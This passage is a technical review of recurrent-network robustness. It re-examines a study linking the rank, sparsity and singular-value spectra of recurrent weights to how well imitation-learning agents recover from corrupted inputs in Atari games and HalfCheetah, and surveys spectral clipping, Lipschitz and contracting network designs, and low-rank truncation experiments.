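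The imitating networks learned to predict the expert's actions in open loop, then acted in closed loop. In the games, three convolutional layers processed each image before it reached a recurrent layer with 64 hidden units. In HalfCheetah, where an observation is a list of numbers, two ordinary layers of 256 units replaced the convolutional layers.

Tumma and colleagues used a plain recurrent network, an LSTM, a GRU or a CfC as the recurrent layer. Its recurrent matrices had rank 1, 5, 16, 27 or 64 (full rank), and a mask removed none, 20%, 50% or 80% of their connections. They trained each of the 20 combinations per architecture with three random seeds, so that the result would not depend on a single mask. This produced 240 recurrent networks per environment, and they added a network without recurrence for comparison. They chose the learning rate by the loss on held-out expert data, so the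 corrupted tests did not influence the choice. They ran 10 simulations of each agent and averaged the rewards.

At full rank and without a mask, the recurrent layer of a CfC or GRU has three times as many parameters as that of a plain RNN, and that of an LSTM has about four times as many.

### The corruptions and the reward scale

| Environment | Corruption | Effect on the observation |
|---|---|---|
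| Seaquest and Alien | Cutout | Removes pixels from the centre of the image |
| | Brighten or darken (two separate tests) | Shifts all pixel values up or down by a constant |
| | Noise | Adds uniform random noise |
| | Blur | Applies a Gaussian blur |
| HalfCheetah | Noise | Adds normally distributed noise |
| | Dropout | Hides some of the entries |
| | Offset | Shifts all entries up or down by a constant, with equal probability |

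Tumma and colleagues do not report how strong the corruptions were. They corrupted each input with probability 0.1, so bad inputs were mostly isolated. After any bad input, there is a 59% chance that the next five are all clean. The experiment therefore tests recovery from occasional bad inputs more than operation under lasting corruption such as dusk. In the earlier linear example with $W = 0.99I$, a constant error of length $q$ builds up to $100q$ if it occurs at every step, but to an average of only $10q$ if it occurs at a random tenth of the steps.

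The published rewards also combine the types of corruption, so readers can't tell from them whether a network with fast singular-value decay performed well under random noise but badly under a systematic change such as darkening.

Tumma and colleagues divide each network's reward by the expert's reward under the same conditions, but corruption lowers the expert's reward too. Suppose the expert's reward falls from 1,000 to 500 and an imitating network's falls from 900 to 450. The network scores 0.9 both times, although it has lost half its reward. A score above 1 under corruption means that the network earned more than the expert did under the same corruption, but its own reward may still have fallen.

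Dividing the corrupted score by the clean score shows whether a network lost a larger share of its reward than the expert did. With $R$ for the network's reward and $E$ for the expert's,

$$\frac{R_{shift}/E_{shift}}{R_{clean}/E_{clean}} = \frac{R_{shift}/R_{clean}}{E_{shift}/E_{clean}}$$

In Seaquest, the full-rank plain network without a mask scored 0.92 on clean images and 0.51 on corrupted ones, a ratio of 0.55. This means that the share of its reward it kept under corruption was about half the share the expert kept. The corresponding CfC scored 0.97 on clean images and 1.28 on corrupted ones, a ratio of 1.32.

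### Spectra after training

All the spectra come from Seaquest. CfCs ended training with lower recurrent spectral norms than LSTMs and plain networks. Every recurrent matrix without a mask started with a norm of 1, and the full-rank CfC stayed much closer to that value than the other two. Within each architecture, matrices with lower rank or more sparsity had lower norms. The norms of the input matrices differed much less between architectures, so a larger $W_{in}$ did not offset the CfCs' lower recurrent norms.

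On this evidence, the spectral norm explains why CfCs might be robust. But neither it nor the spectral radius can explain why low rank would help while sparsity does not, because low rank and sparsity each lower both measures. Tumma and colleagues therefore turn to singular-value decay, the only one of their three measures that low rank and sparsity change in opposite directions. In their plots of the trained matrices, the normalised singular values fall faster at lower rank and more slowly at higher sparsity. They take the slower decay as the reason sparse networks don't benefit from their lower norms.

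For gated networks, the reported spectra are averages over several recurrent matrices, so two CfCs with the same average norm can differ considerably in how much they might amplify an error. The earlier bound for one CfC update, $\sqrt{\|W_G\|^2 + \|W_H\|^2} + \|W_F\|/2$, is 1.91 if the two candidate matrices and the gate matrix $W_F$ all have norm 1. If $W_G$ has norm 2 and the others 0.5, the average is still 1 but the bound is 2.31. If $W_F$ has norm 2 and the others 0.5, the bound is 1.71.

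### The dimension of the hidden state

Singular-value decay describes a single multiplication by $W$, so Tumma and colleagues also measured how many dimensions the networks' activity occupied over whole simulations. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. If the first five directions account for nearly all the variance, the activity is low-dimensional. They analyzed the recurrent contribution $Wh_{t-1}$, the input contribution $W_{in}x_t$ and the hidden state separately.

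On clean images, the recurrent contribution occupied fewer dimensions at lower rank and more at higher sparsity. This agrees with the explanation based on singular-value decay, but part of the result follows from how the matrices are built. A rank-5 matrix without a mask, which can remove this limit, can only produce vectors in a five-dimensional subspace, so the first five directions account for all the variance whatever the network has learned.

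The measurements with noisy images are more informative. With noise, the input contribution and the hidden state also occupied more dimensions as rank rose in CfCs, LSTMs and plain recurrent networks, although no mask or rank limit applies to $W_{in}$. Tumma and colleagues suggest that a low-rank network filters out some of the noise, acts more consistently and so meets less varied inputs. This is plausible in closed loop, but a network that plays badly may also see different parts of the game. Poor play would then explain the change in its inputs, regardless of how its recurrent matrix affects noise.

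Sparsity had no such effect on the input contribution or the hidden state. Tumma and colleagues hypothesize that two effects cancel, because sparsity shortens the network's memory but slows the singular-value decay. They did not test this. The share of variance in five directions also does not measure size, so a large error along one direction counts as simpler than many tiny errors along different ones.

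CfC activity had fewer dimensions than LSTM or plain-network activity, which Tumma and colleagues treat as another reason for CfC robustness. Because the gate distinguishes a CfC from a plain network, they also measured how far its values were from 0.5 on average. This distance grew as rank fell, so low-rank CfCs come closer to choosing one of their two candidates instead of blending them. This could reduce sensitivity in a way that neither spectral measure captures, because the gate's own contribution to the Jacobian contains the factor $g(1-g)$, which falls from 0.25 at $g = 0.5$ to 0.09 at $g = 0.9$.

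### How far training moved the weights

Tumma and colleagues then asked why CfCs respond best to low-rank initialization. They wrote each trained matrix as $W = W_0 + \Delta W$, where $W_0$ is the initial matrix and $\Delta W$ is the change during training. The idea comes from *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, in which Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues trained networks on neuroscience tasks and found that low-rank matrices could describe the changes.

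In Seaquest, training changed the recurrent matrix by more than the matrix's starting Frobenius norm, and the change was smallest in CfCs. Tumma and colleagues interpret this as a "task dimension gap". They argue that copying an expert offline encourages high-rank changes, while acting under distribution shift calls for low-rank dynamics, and that CfCs do best because they stay closest to their low-rank starting point.

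The Frobenius norm measures the size of a change, not its rank. For example, the rank-1 matrix $16uu^T$, where $u$ has length 1, has Frobenius norm 16, while a 64 by 64 orthogonal matrix, which has 64 equal singular values, has Frobenius norm 8. The CfC weights moved less, which helps explain their lower spectral norms, but showing that they moved in fewer directions would require the stable rank of $\Delta W$.

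Ger and Barak found a single outlying eigenvalue after closed-loop training, which provides some indirect support for the gap. Their networks' recurrent weights started so weak that training produced nearly all of the final matrix, and the outlier remained when they penalised control effort at two strengths. However, their task was far simpler than Seaquest, and a non-normal matrix can have large singular values even when all but one of its eigenvalues are small.

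### Rewards on clean observations

The rewards provide a direct check of this explanation. All averages from here on are calculated from the published tables, with equal weight for every combination of rank and sparsity.

In Tumma and colleagues' table of Seaquest scores on clean images, the average is 0.92 for both LSTMs and plain networks, 0.89 for GRUs and 0.85 for CfCs. The highest single score, 1.07, belongs to a plain network with rank 16 and 80% of its connections removed. These results don't support their claims that the best players are CfCs and LSTMs with high rank and low sparsity, that plain networks generally do worse than CfCs, and that GRUs do poorly.

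They attribute the clean results to differences in memory. Gradients fade slowly through an LSTM, so they suggest that removing connections helps by shortening its memory, while CfCs and plain networks already forget quickly and gain nothing. Consistent with this account, raising sparsity from 0 to 0.8 lowers the average clean score more in CfCs (from 0.91 to 0.80) than in LSTMs (from 0.95 to 0.90). But the average stays at 0.93 in plain networks, so a short memory can't be the whole reason sparse CfCs play worse.

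### Lower rank under corruption

The paper reports that CfCs with low rank and low sparsity perform best in Seaquest under distribution shift, but the highest CfC score in the table is 1.28, for the full-rank network without a mask. The CfC with rank 5 and sparsity 0.2 scores 1.26, a negligible difference. Among the CfCs without a mask, however, the four lower ranks average only 0.99.

The full-rank CfC is the most robust network in the environment where Tumma and colleagues measured the spectra. Both spectral measures predict that it should be among the least robust, because within each architecture, higher-rank networks have a larger spectral norm after training and slower singular-value decay.

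Other networks fit the prediction better. The table compares full-rank networks with the average of the four lower ranks, without masks and under corruption.

| Network | Seaquest: full rank, lower ranks | Alien: full rank, lower ranks | HalfCheetah: full rank, lower ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CfC | 1.28, 0.99 | 0.44, 0.80 | 0.90, 0.86 |
| LSTM | 0.58, about 0.7 | 0.65, 0.76 | 0.89, 0.86 |
| Plain | 0.51, 0.81 | 0.58, 0.71 | 0.82, 0.86 |
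| GRU | 0.78, 0.78 | 0.69, 0.71 | 0.89, 0.87 |

Lower rank goes with higher scores for plain networks and LSTMs in both games, and the effect is large for plain networks in Seaquest. The CfCs in Alien are the strongest evidence for low rank. From rank 1 to full rank, their clean scores are 0.59, 0.52, 0.94, 1.10 and 1.20, while their corrupted scores are 0.81, 1.10, 0.80, 0.48 and 0.44. The full-rank CfC scored highest on clean images and lowest on corrupted ones, as one would expect if high rank lets a network fit details of the training data that corruption then disturbs.

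In HalfCheetah, rank has little effect on reward when observations are corrupted. Every recurrent network in the table scores between 0.795 and 0.919 under corruption, whatever its architecture, rank or sparsity. The corruptions may have been too weak to separate the networks, or the running gait may correct itself.

The networks without recurrence have no hidden state that could carry an error forward. Their ratio of corrupted to clean score was 0.75 in Seaquest and 1.05 in Alien. Full-rank plain networks without a mask had lower ratios, at 0.55 and 0.60, as did the corresponding LSTMs, at 0.64 and 0.65. This is consistent with errors persisting through the recurrent weights. But the full-rank GRU had higher ratios than the networks without recurrence in both games, at 0.95 and 1.15, so a hidden state does not in itself make a network less robust.

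### Sparsity under corruption

If decay is what separates the two kinds of pruning, sparsity should bring little benefit or do harm. Its average effect depends on the architecture and the environment:

| Network | Seaquest: sparsity 0, 0.8 | Alien: sparsity 0, 0.8 | HalfCheetah: sparsity 0, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CfC | 1.05, 0.85 | 0.73, 0.63 | 0.87, 0.85 |
| LSTM | 0.68, 0.77 | 0.74, 0.69 | 0.87, 0.89 |
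| Plain | 0.75, 0.78 | 0.68, 0.61 | 0.85, 0.84 |
| GRU | 0.78, 0.67 | 0.70, 0.77 | 0.87, 0.87 |

CfCs in Seaquest behave as Tumma and colleagues say. Sparsity lowers their average score by 19% under corruption, but also by 12% on clean observations, so part of the decline is a general loss of skill. For LSTMs and plain networks in the same game, scores under corruption rise with sparsity, which fits the falling spectral norm better than the slower singular-value decay. In Alien, scores under corruption for these two network types fall with sparsity.

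Averaging over rank may be the wrong test, because a mask affects decay differently at different ranks. In the starting weights, it moves the stable rank towards about 16, so decay should slow in a rank-5 matrix, change little at rank 16, and speed up at rank 27 and full rank. If training preserves this pattern and decay determines robustness, a mask should hurt the rank-5 networks and help the high-rank ones. If the spectral norm determines robustness, a mask should help at every rank, since the trained norm falls with sparsity at all of them.

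The next table gives the change in score under corruption when sparsity rises from 0 to 0.8.

| Network and game | Rank 5 | Rank 16 | Rank 27 | Full rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC, Alien | −0.59 | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.16 |
| LSTM, Alien | −0.18 | −0.01 | −0.09 | +0.01 |
| Plain, Alien | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| LSTM, Seaquest | +0.22 | −0.04 | −0.04 | +0.20 |
| Plain, Seaquest | +0.05 | −0.23 | 0.00 | +0.27 |

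The scores of CfCs in Alien closely follow the pattern expected from singular-value decay, which is better evidence for the measure than anything Tumma and colleagues cite from their reward tables. At rank 5, the scores fall with sparsity, from 1.10 to 0.78, 0.67 and 0.51. The LSTMs in Seaquest contradict the measure just as clearly. A mask should slow the decay at rank 5, but their scores rise with sparsity, from 0.67 to 0.71, 0.82 and 0.89. Plain networks in Alien get slightly worse at every rank, which fits neither measure.

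### What three seeds and one set of spectra can support

Small differences in these tables are weak evidence of an effect. For plain networks in Seaquest, sparsity raises the average score by 0.04, but the changes at the five ranks range from −0.23 to +0.27. The standard error of the average change, calculated from those five values, is about 0.08, so the rise could easily be due to chance. The changes for LSTMs vary less, but their average rise of 0.09 is only about one and a half standard errors.

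The published standard errors look much smaller, often 0.02 to 0.06 in the games and below 0.01 in HalfCheetah, but they seem to leave out much of the variation between trained networks. In Alien, the rank-16 CfCs score 0.80, 1.05, 0.30 and 0.55 as sparsity rises, with standard errors of 0.05 or less. A smooth effect of sparsity would not produce that sequence. With three seeds per combination, one network that fails to learn a usable policy can lower the average by a third.

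In Alien, five combinations (two LSTMs and three GRUs) score only 0.08 to 0.10 under corruption, with standard errors printed as zero. The same combinations scored 0.54 to 0.93 on clean images. Such low, uniform scores look more like a stuck agent or a fault in the evaluation than errors growing gradually in the hidden state. They also distort the comparison between architectures. Averaged over all combinations, the Alien scores under corruption are 0.71 for GRUs, 0.68 for plain recurrent networks, 0.65 for CfCs and 0.62 for LSTMs. Excluding the five low-scoring combinations raises GRUs to 0.82 and LSTMs to 0.68, which leaves CfCs last. The network without recurrence scored 0.67.

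CfCs show a clear advantage under corruption only in Seaquest, the one environment with published spectra. Tumma and colleagues left GRUs out of most of their analysis because they performed poorly, but the omission matters because GRUs did well in Alien. If GRUs had high spectral norms there, the case for spectral norm as a measure of robustness would weaken considerably, whereas low norms would give it a second example.

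The Seaquest comparison is also between groups of networks. As a group, CfCs have lower norms and higher corrupted scores than LSTMs and plain networks, but they also have a different update rule, a different number of parameters and lower-dimensional activity. Any of these could be responsible. A more direct test would check whether, among the 60 CfCs trained on Seaquest, those with lower norms or faster decay scored higher, separately for each type of corruption. Repeating this within LSTMs and within plain networks would show whether the relation holds across architectures. Tumma and colleagues publish averages and plots, which are not enough for these tests.

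The rewards support a narrower claim than the paper's summary does. When observations were corrupted, reducing the rank before training often improved the scores of plain networks and LSTMs in both games, and of CfCs in Alien. Low rank also reduces the number of parameters, so these results have practical value even if the spectral explanation is wrong.

### Later work on liquid networks and learned spectra

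The conference selected the paper as a spotlight, which Tumma and colleagues describe in their slides as the top 5%. No one appears to have replicated the work independently, and later studies approach the question differently.

CfCs are liquid neural networks, a family designed from equations for states that change continuously in time. Zong, Bierly and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization*, review this family alongside LSTMs and GRUs. They see potential for generalisation to unfamiliar data, and suggest that robustness may come from time constants that adapt to the current input and state. This explanation competes with the spectral one, since such a network's response changes from step to step while its weights stay fixed. Their evidence for CfCs is mixed, as a CfC and a GRU performed similarly under mild noise, but the CfC's error grew more at the strongest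 noise level.

*Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026) measures the whole path from input to hidden state instead of using weight spectra. It fits a linear model to a trained LSTM, treats a distribution shift as a disturbance added to the input, and calculates the model's $H_\infty$ norm. This norm is the largest factor by which a sustained disturbance of any frequency can grow on its way to the state. In a linear network with one unit, recurrent weight $a$ between 0 and 1 and input weight $b$, it equals $|b|/(1-a)$, so it reflects both accumulation over time and the size of the input weight, whereas the spectral norm of the recurrent matrix is just $a$. The method's weakness is that the fitted model may describe the LSTM poorly on inputs far from the data used for the fit. The paper also adds a layer to the trained LSTM to suppress the effect of such disturbances.

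*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* is the closest later study to report singular values for agents in closed loop. In its main task, an agent must stop in a reward zone on a virtual track. On half of the trials no signal marks the zone, so the agent must work out its position by adding up its speed over time. The agents learned by reinforcement in closed loop, not by imitation, and the evaluation included 162 models with varying architectures. The agents still found the zone when their speeds came from distributions they had not encountered in training.

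The trained recurrent matrices had full rank, but their first two singular values were on average 5.2 times as large as the mean of the rest. Activity along the two leading output directions tracked the agent's position and contained almost no information about speed. If the reasoning in the 2024 proposal is right, the many weak directions are at best unnecessary for robustness.

An experiment with a single disturbance suggests the opposite. The researchers changed the agent's speed for one step, which pushed activity along the two leading directions away from the value for the correct position. The full network corrected this error at the next step. When the researchers removed all but the two leading directions just before the correction, the error remained. The weak directions carried information about recent speed and together provided the correction. Unlike the blur in an image, unfamiliar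 speeds from a new distribution are information the agent has to use. For a shift of that kind, suppressing everything outside the leading directions removes what the network needs to recover.

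## What happens when the spectrum is constrained or cut

Comparing trained networks can't show whether the recurrent spectrum causes differences in robustness, because the networks also differ in many other ways. Changing the spectrum deliberately is a better test. Researchers have done this by limiting the spectral norm during training, designing networks in which old errors must fade, and removing directions with small singular values from trained networks.

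### Clipping the singular values

In 2018, Miller and Hardt used the most direct method. They trained plain networks by gradient descent and, after every update, computed the singular value decomposition of $W$ and lowered any singular value of 1 or more to just below 1. Dividing the whole matrix by its spectral norm would also bring the norm down to 1, but it has a different effect on the other singular values, as this small example shows:

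| Treatment | Singular values | Root-mean-square error | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 2, 1, 0.5 | 2.30 | 1.33 |
| Clip at 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.90 | 3.25 |
| Divide by 4 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.58 | 1.33 |

Clipping the largest singular values lowers the spectral norm but makes the singular values decay more slowly. Tumma and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a lower norm should help robustness and slower decay should hurt it. Because clipping changes both, an experiment that uses it can't isolate the effect of either.

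On clean data, the plain networks did about as well with clipping as without. With clipping, perplexity on Wikitext-2 improved slightly, from 146.7 to 143.5, and character-level prediction got slightly worse, from 1.8 to 1.9 bits per character. Miller and Hardt tuned the training settings for the unconstrained networks and did not retune them for clipping, so the comparison if anything favours the unconstrained networks. They did not test any network on corrupted inputs.

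They also proved that networks of this kind have no long-term memory. Suppose every update shrinks differences between hidden states to at most $\lambda$ times their size, with $\lambda < 1$, and a single input can add at most $B$ to the hidden state. All inputs more than $k$ steps old then change the hidden state by at most $\varepsilon$ in total if

$$k \geq \frac{\log\left(B/((1-\lambda)\varepsilon)\right)}{\log(1/\lambda)}$$

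With $\lambda = 0.9$, $B = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this takes 66 steps, so a feedforward network that sees only the last 66 inputs could produce nearly the same hidden state. The result applies to both corrupted and useful images.

On short musical sequences, unconstrained networks predicted the next notes better than constrained ones, and their updates could stretch differences by a factor of about 3.5. When Miller and Hardt trained on longer sequences, the factor fell to about 1.5 and the advantage disappeared.

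### Orthogonal and Lipschitz networks

An orthogonal parameterisation fixes every singular value of $W$ at 1. One way to do this is to train a skew-symmetric matrix $K$, for which $K^T = -K$, and use its matrix exponential as $W$. For two units,

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\theta \\ \theta & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{gives}\quad e^K = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}$$

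Training can change how an orthogonal $W$ rotates the hidden state but can't make it stretch or shrink anything. *Lipschitz Recurrent Neural Networks* (Erichson, Azencot and colleagues, 2020) lists an orthogonal network that classified 98.4% of handwritten digits correctly when it read the images one pixel at a time, compared with 97.3% for an LSTM with about as many parameters. Orthogonal matrices preserve old information well, but Miller and Hardt cite a finding that holding the norm at exactly 1 hurt performance on several tasks, and that letting it vary slightly around 1 worked better. Chen and colleagues derived a bound on the gap between training and test error that grows in proportion to sequence length when the norm is 1, but hardly depends on length when the norm is below 1.

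Erichson and colleagues' own design relaxes the constraint. Their hidden state changes continuously in time:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = Ah + \tanh(Wh + W_{in}x + b)$$

They build both $A$ and $W$ from trainable matrices $M$ by the same formula:

$$(1-\beta)(M + M^T) + \beta(M - M^T) - \gamma I$$

The symmetric part, $M + M^T$, makes the state grow or shrink, and the skew-symmetric part, $M - M^T$, rotates it. The parameter $\beta$ sets the balance between them, and $\gamma$ adds decay in every direction. The hidden state settles to its equilibrium from any starting point if $W$ is invertible and every eigenvalue of the symmetric part of $A$ is negative and larger in absolute value than the spectral norm of $W$.

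This condition allows $W$ to have a norm above 1. For example, if $A = -2I$, $W$ has norm 1.5, and the time step is 0.1, each step multiplies a small error by $0.8I + 0.1SW$, where $S$ contains the slopes of tanh. The norm of this matrix is at most 0.95, so the error shrinks by at least 5% per step, even though $W$ alone could enlarge it by 50%.

Erichson and colleagues then attacked three continuous-time networks that had reached similar training losses on handwritten digits. Projected gradient descent changes the input in small steps that increase the loss, and DeepFool searches for a small change that flips the classification. The table gives accuracy under attack:

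| Network | Projected gradient descent | DeepFool, Euclidean size | DeepFool, largest change to any entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 88.5% | 69.6% | 44.5% |
| Skew-symmetric $W$ with added decay | 84.7% | 83.4% | 44.3% |
| Lipschitz network | 93.0% | 89.2% | 54.1% |

The Lipschitz network also held up better than the other two under white noise and when random pixels turned black or white. But constraining $W$ doesn't explain its whole advantage. The network with the skew-symmetric $W$ did worse than the unconstrained one under projected gradient descent, and the Lipschitz network differs from both in having the linear term $Ah$. Erichson and colleagues also concede that training can move the weights out of the region where their stability condition holds, so the experiment is better evidence for the design as a whole than for the spectral norm.

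### Networks that contract whatever their weights

Clipping corrects the weights after each update. A *direct parameterisation* needs no such correction, because it converts any list of numbers into the weights of a network that forgets its starting state. *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (2021) introduced one for networks that connect a linear system to a layer of activation functions in a feedback loop. This parameterisation can also guarantee an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant of the map from input sequence to output sequence, which accounts for the input and output weights as well as $W$.

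The main test used vibration measurements from an F-16 fighter jet with a shaker mounted on its wing. The networks learned to predict the accelerations at three points on the aircraft. For each trained network, gradient ascent searched for the pair of input sequences with the largest ratio of output change to input change:

| Guaranteed limit on the ratio | Largest ratio found | Prediction error on test data |
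|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| None | 91.0 | 16.2% |

Compared with no limit, a limit of 10 makes the network about ten times less sensitive but nearly doubles its error on clean data. As a rough guide, if the input and output sequences have equal norms and the worst-case error from corruption adds to the prediction error, the most constrained network is better only when the corruption exceeds about 0.17% of the input. The threshold would be higher for random corruption, which rarely points in the worst direction.

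The network in the last row also contracts, so its old errors fade, but it is the most sensitive in the table. How quickly a network's old errors fade is separate from how strongly it reacts to new ones. Ordinary networks were even more sensitive. For small adversarial changes, the ratio was 980 for a plain network and 290 for an LSTM, compared with 37 and 8.6 for two networks with guaranteed limits.

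The drawback of these networks is speed, because each step requires solving an equation for the activations. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025), in *R2DN*, replace that equation with an ordinary deep network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. With a single hidden unit, their construction is simple enough to check by hand. The update is

$$h_t = a\,h_{t-1} + b\,\phi(c\,h_{t-1} + \dots) + \dots$$

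where $\phi$ is the deep network and the dots stand for input and bias terms. Training chooses a 2 by 2 matrix $X$ and two numbers $m$ and $c$, without any restriction. Write $p$ and $q$ for the diagonal entries of $X^TX$ and $r$ for its off-diagonal entry. The weights are then

$$a = \frac{r}{E}, \qquad b = \frac{m}{E}, \qquad E = \tfrac12(p + q + m^2 + c^2) + \varepsilon$$

with a small positive constant $\varepsilon$. An update can stretch an error by at most $|a| + |bc|$, which equals $(|r| + |mc|)/E$. Since $|r|$ never exceeds $(p+q)/2$ and $|mc|$ never exceeds $(m^2+c^2)/2$, this factor is always below 1. For example, if $X$ has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1) and $m = c = 1$, then $a$ is about 0.5, $b$ about 0.25 and the factor about 0.75.

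In tests on system identification, state estimation, control and image classification, the new networks trained and ran up to ten times faster than the 2021 design, with similar performance. Training can rescale the signals that pass between $\phi$ and the linear system, which makes it less restrictive to require that $\phi$ have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) applies the 2021 design to flight control and treats the design's Lipschitz bounds as essential for stability when the model of the system is inexact.

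### Better noise tolerance with a larger norm

The strongest evidence against limiting the norm of $W$ alone comes from Amini, Liu and Motee (2021), in *Robust Learning of Recurrent Neural Networks in Presence of Exogenous Noise*. They measure robustness by the expected squared difference between the network's output $\tilde y_t$ with noisy inputs and its output $y_t$ with clean ones. For a plain network with a spectral norm below 1 and input noise of total variance $v$ at each step, they prove that in the long run

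$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde y_t - y_t\|^2 \leq \frac{\|W_{in}\|^2\,\|W_{out}\|^2}{1 - \|W\|^2}\,v$$

They compared four ways of training plain networks with 60 hidden units to classify handwritten digits, one row of pixels at a time. The first was ordinary training, and the second was clipping by Miller and Hardt's method. The other two added a penalty to the training loss, so that training favored weights that were both accurate and less sensitive to noise. One penalty was a finite-step version of this bound, which also works for norms above 1.

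The other penalty estimated the output variance directly. Write $P_t$ for the covariance of the error in the hidden state, $J_t$ for the Jacobian at step $t$, $G_t$ for the matrix of derivatives with respect to the input, and $\Sigma$ for the covariance of the input noise. The estimate follows

$$P_t = J_t P_{t-1} J_t^T + G_t \Sigma G_t^T$$

and the penalty is proportional to the trace of $W_{out} P_t W_{out}^T$, summed over time. It takes into account the slopes on real inputs, all the singular values and the way the directions line up between steps, whereas the bound contains only three spectral norms.

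The table gives the noise level at which each network misclassified 3%, 5% or 10% of the digits, so higher numbers are better:

| Training method | Spectral norm of $W$ | 3% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 0.961 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary | 3.959 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Penalty on the bound | 1.033 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Penalty on estimated variance | 2.959 | 0.81 | 1.47 | 1.83 |

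The network with the lowest norm tolerated the least noise, and the most robust network had a norm near 3. Two networks with nearly equal norms, 0.961 and 1.033, differed almost fourfold in the noise they tolerated at 10% error.

Amini and colleagues point out that clipping acts only on $W$, while the output error also depends on $W_{in}$. Both penalties discourage large input weights as well. They also attribute the result to vanishing gradients, which make it harder to learn from early rows. The clipped network was less accurate even without noise, so it started closer to 3% errors. Clipping may also have slowed singular-value decay. If so, the result would fit the second half of the 2024 proposal, but a single spectral norm per network isn't enough to check this.

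The bound is also loose at large norms. Over 28 steps with equal input and output norms, it allows an output error about $4 \times 10^{15}$ times larger for the ordinary network than for the clipped one, yet the ordinary network tolerated more than twice as much noise. These results cover only random Gaussian noise, the kind the penalties assumed. A disturbance that affects every row the same way, such as a smear on a lens, could give a different ranking.

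### A memory that forgets errors also forgets signals

A one-unit linear network shows how a larger recurrent weight can help against noise. Suppose it reads 28 inputs, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and one input also contains a useful signal of size 1. The table compares the signal that remains at the end with the accumulated noise.

| Recurrent weight | Accumulated noise | Signal-to-noise ratio, signal in first input | Signal-to-noise ratio, signal in last input |
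|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.025 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 1.1 | 31 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

The weight of 0.9 keeps the noise lowest but nearly erases a signal from the first input. The weight of 1.1 produces almost 14 times as much noise, yet its signal-to-noise ratio for that input is 16 times higher. The ranking reverses for the last input. The weight that protects best depends on when the important information arrives, which neither the spectral norm nor the decay curve shows.

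A longer memory also lets systematic errors build up. To keep half of a signal for $T$ steps, a linear unit needs a recurrent weight of $0.5^{1/T}$. A constant input error of size $q$ then accumulates to about $1.44Tq$. For a memory of 100 steps, that is about $145q$. Lowering the weight reduces this total but also shortens the memory.

A network with many units can partly avoid this trade-off by keeping signals in directions that preserve them and letting errors fall into directions that fade. This works only if the signals and errors point in different directions. A network can also use extra information to correct an error after it occurs. The path-integration networks in the previous section do this, and they let us test what happens when the weak singular directions are removed.

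### Cutting off the weak directions

In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, the study of agents on a virtual track, Hawes and Nolan focused on a network of 512 ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. After training the network, they rebuilt its recurrent matrix from only the $k$ largest singular values and their directions, then ran the agent without retraining it.

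This cut leaves the spectral norm unchanged and makes the singular values decay faster. By the 2024 argument, the agent should become more robust. If the two leading singular values were equal and 5.2 times as large as the other 510, which were also equal to one another, keeping 128 directions would reduce the stable rank from about 21 to 6.7. The root-mean-square error after one multiplication would fall to about 57% of its previous value.

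Reducing the network's rank made performance worse. At the speeds used in training, a network with five directions earned more than 75% of the reward, but the agent kept stopping after passing the reward zone. The network needed at least 224 directions to earn more than 99%. When Hawes and Nolan halved the speeds, the network with 128 directions earned no reward on trials without a cue. Low-rank networks still did well on trials with a cue, where the agent didn't need to remember its position.

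The results at doubled speeds show that reward can be misleading. Judged by reward, some networks with very few directions seemed to do better than at normal speed, but they consistently made their first stop too early on the track. Networks needed more than 128 directions to place that stop as accurately as the full network did.

The experiment also shows that activity can be low-dimensional without the weights being low-rank. Hawes and Nolan left the weights unchanged and restricted the hidden state to its leading principal components. Fifteen components were enough for more than 99% of the reward at the trained speeds, but unfamiliar speeds required more than 35. The network therefore needs far fewer dimensions in its activity than in its weight matrix $W$. Many weak directions of $W$ can contribute to the same few components of activity, and restricting the activity preserves those contributions.

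### How weak directions influence strong ones

To see how the weak directions correct the agent's estimate of its position, Hawes and Nolan rewrote $W$ in terms of its output singular vectors. In these coordinates, the connection from direction $j$ to direction $i$ is

$$u_i^T W u_j = \sigma_i\,v_i^T u_j$$

The effect of activity along $u_j$ on $u_1$ scales with $\sigma_1$, the singular value of the receiving direction, rather than with $\sigma_j$. Activity along a weak direction $u_j$ can therefore strongly affect $u_1$ if $u_j$ overlaps with $v_1$. A small $\sigma_j$ limits how strongly the previous hidden state drives activity along $u_j$, but new inputs can still drive it directly.

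In the trained network, the two leading directions had strong connections to themselves and received many weak connections from the other directions. Hawes and Nolan deleted selected connections and tested the agent at half speed on trials without cues. Deleting either leading direction's self-connection, or the inputs it received from the later directions, reduced the reward to zero. Deleting the self-connections of the fourth and later directions had no effect. The network depends on the strong directions for memory and on information from the weak ones to keep that memory accurate.

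If a linear network kept only the two leading directions of $W$ for one update, its new activity along $u_1$ and $u_2$ would be exactly the same, because $\sigma_1 v_1^T h$ and $\sigma_2 v_2^T h$ would not change. In the actual network, this cut left errors along both. ReLU can produce such errors because whether a unit is active depends on the sum of all its inputs, including those that arrive through weak directions. Restoring the third and fourth directions reduced the error, but correcting it as well as the full network did took more than 224 directions.

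Results were similar in a two-dimensional maze. With 64 directions, the agent earned the maximum reward with and without cues. However, it took less efficient routes, and its activity gave a less accurate estimate of its location. After a sudden change in speed, errors along the leading direction stayed below 0.2 units of activity in the full network but exceeded 1.0 when only two directions remained.

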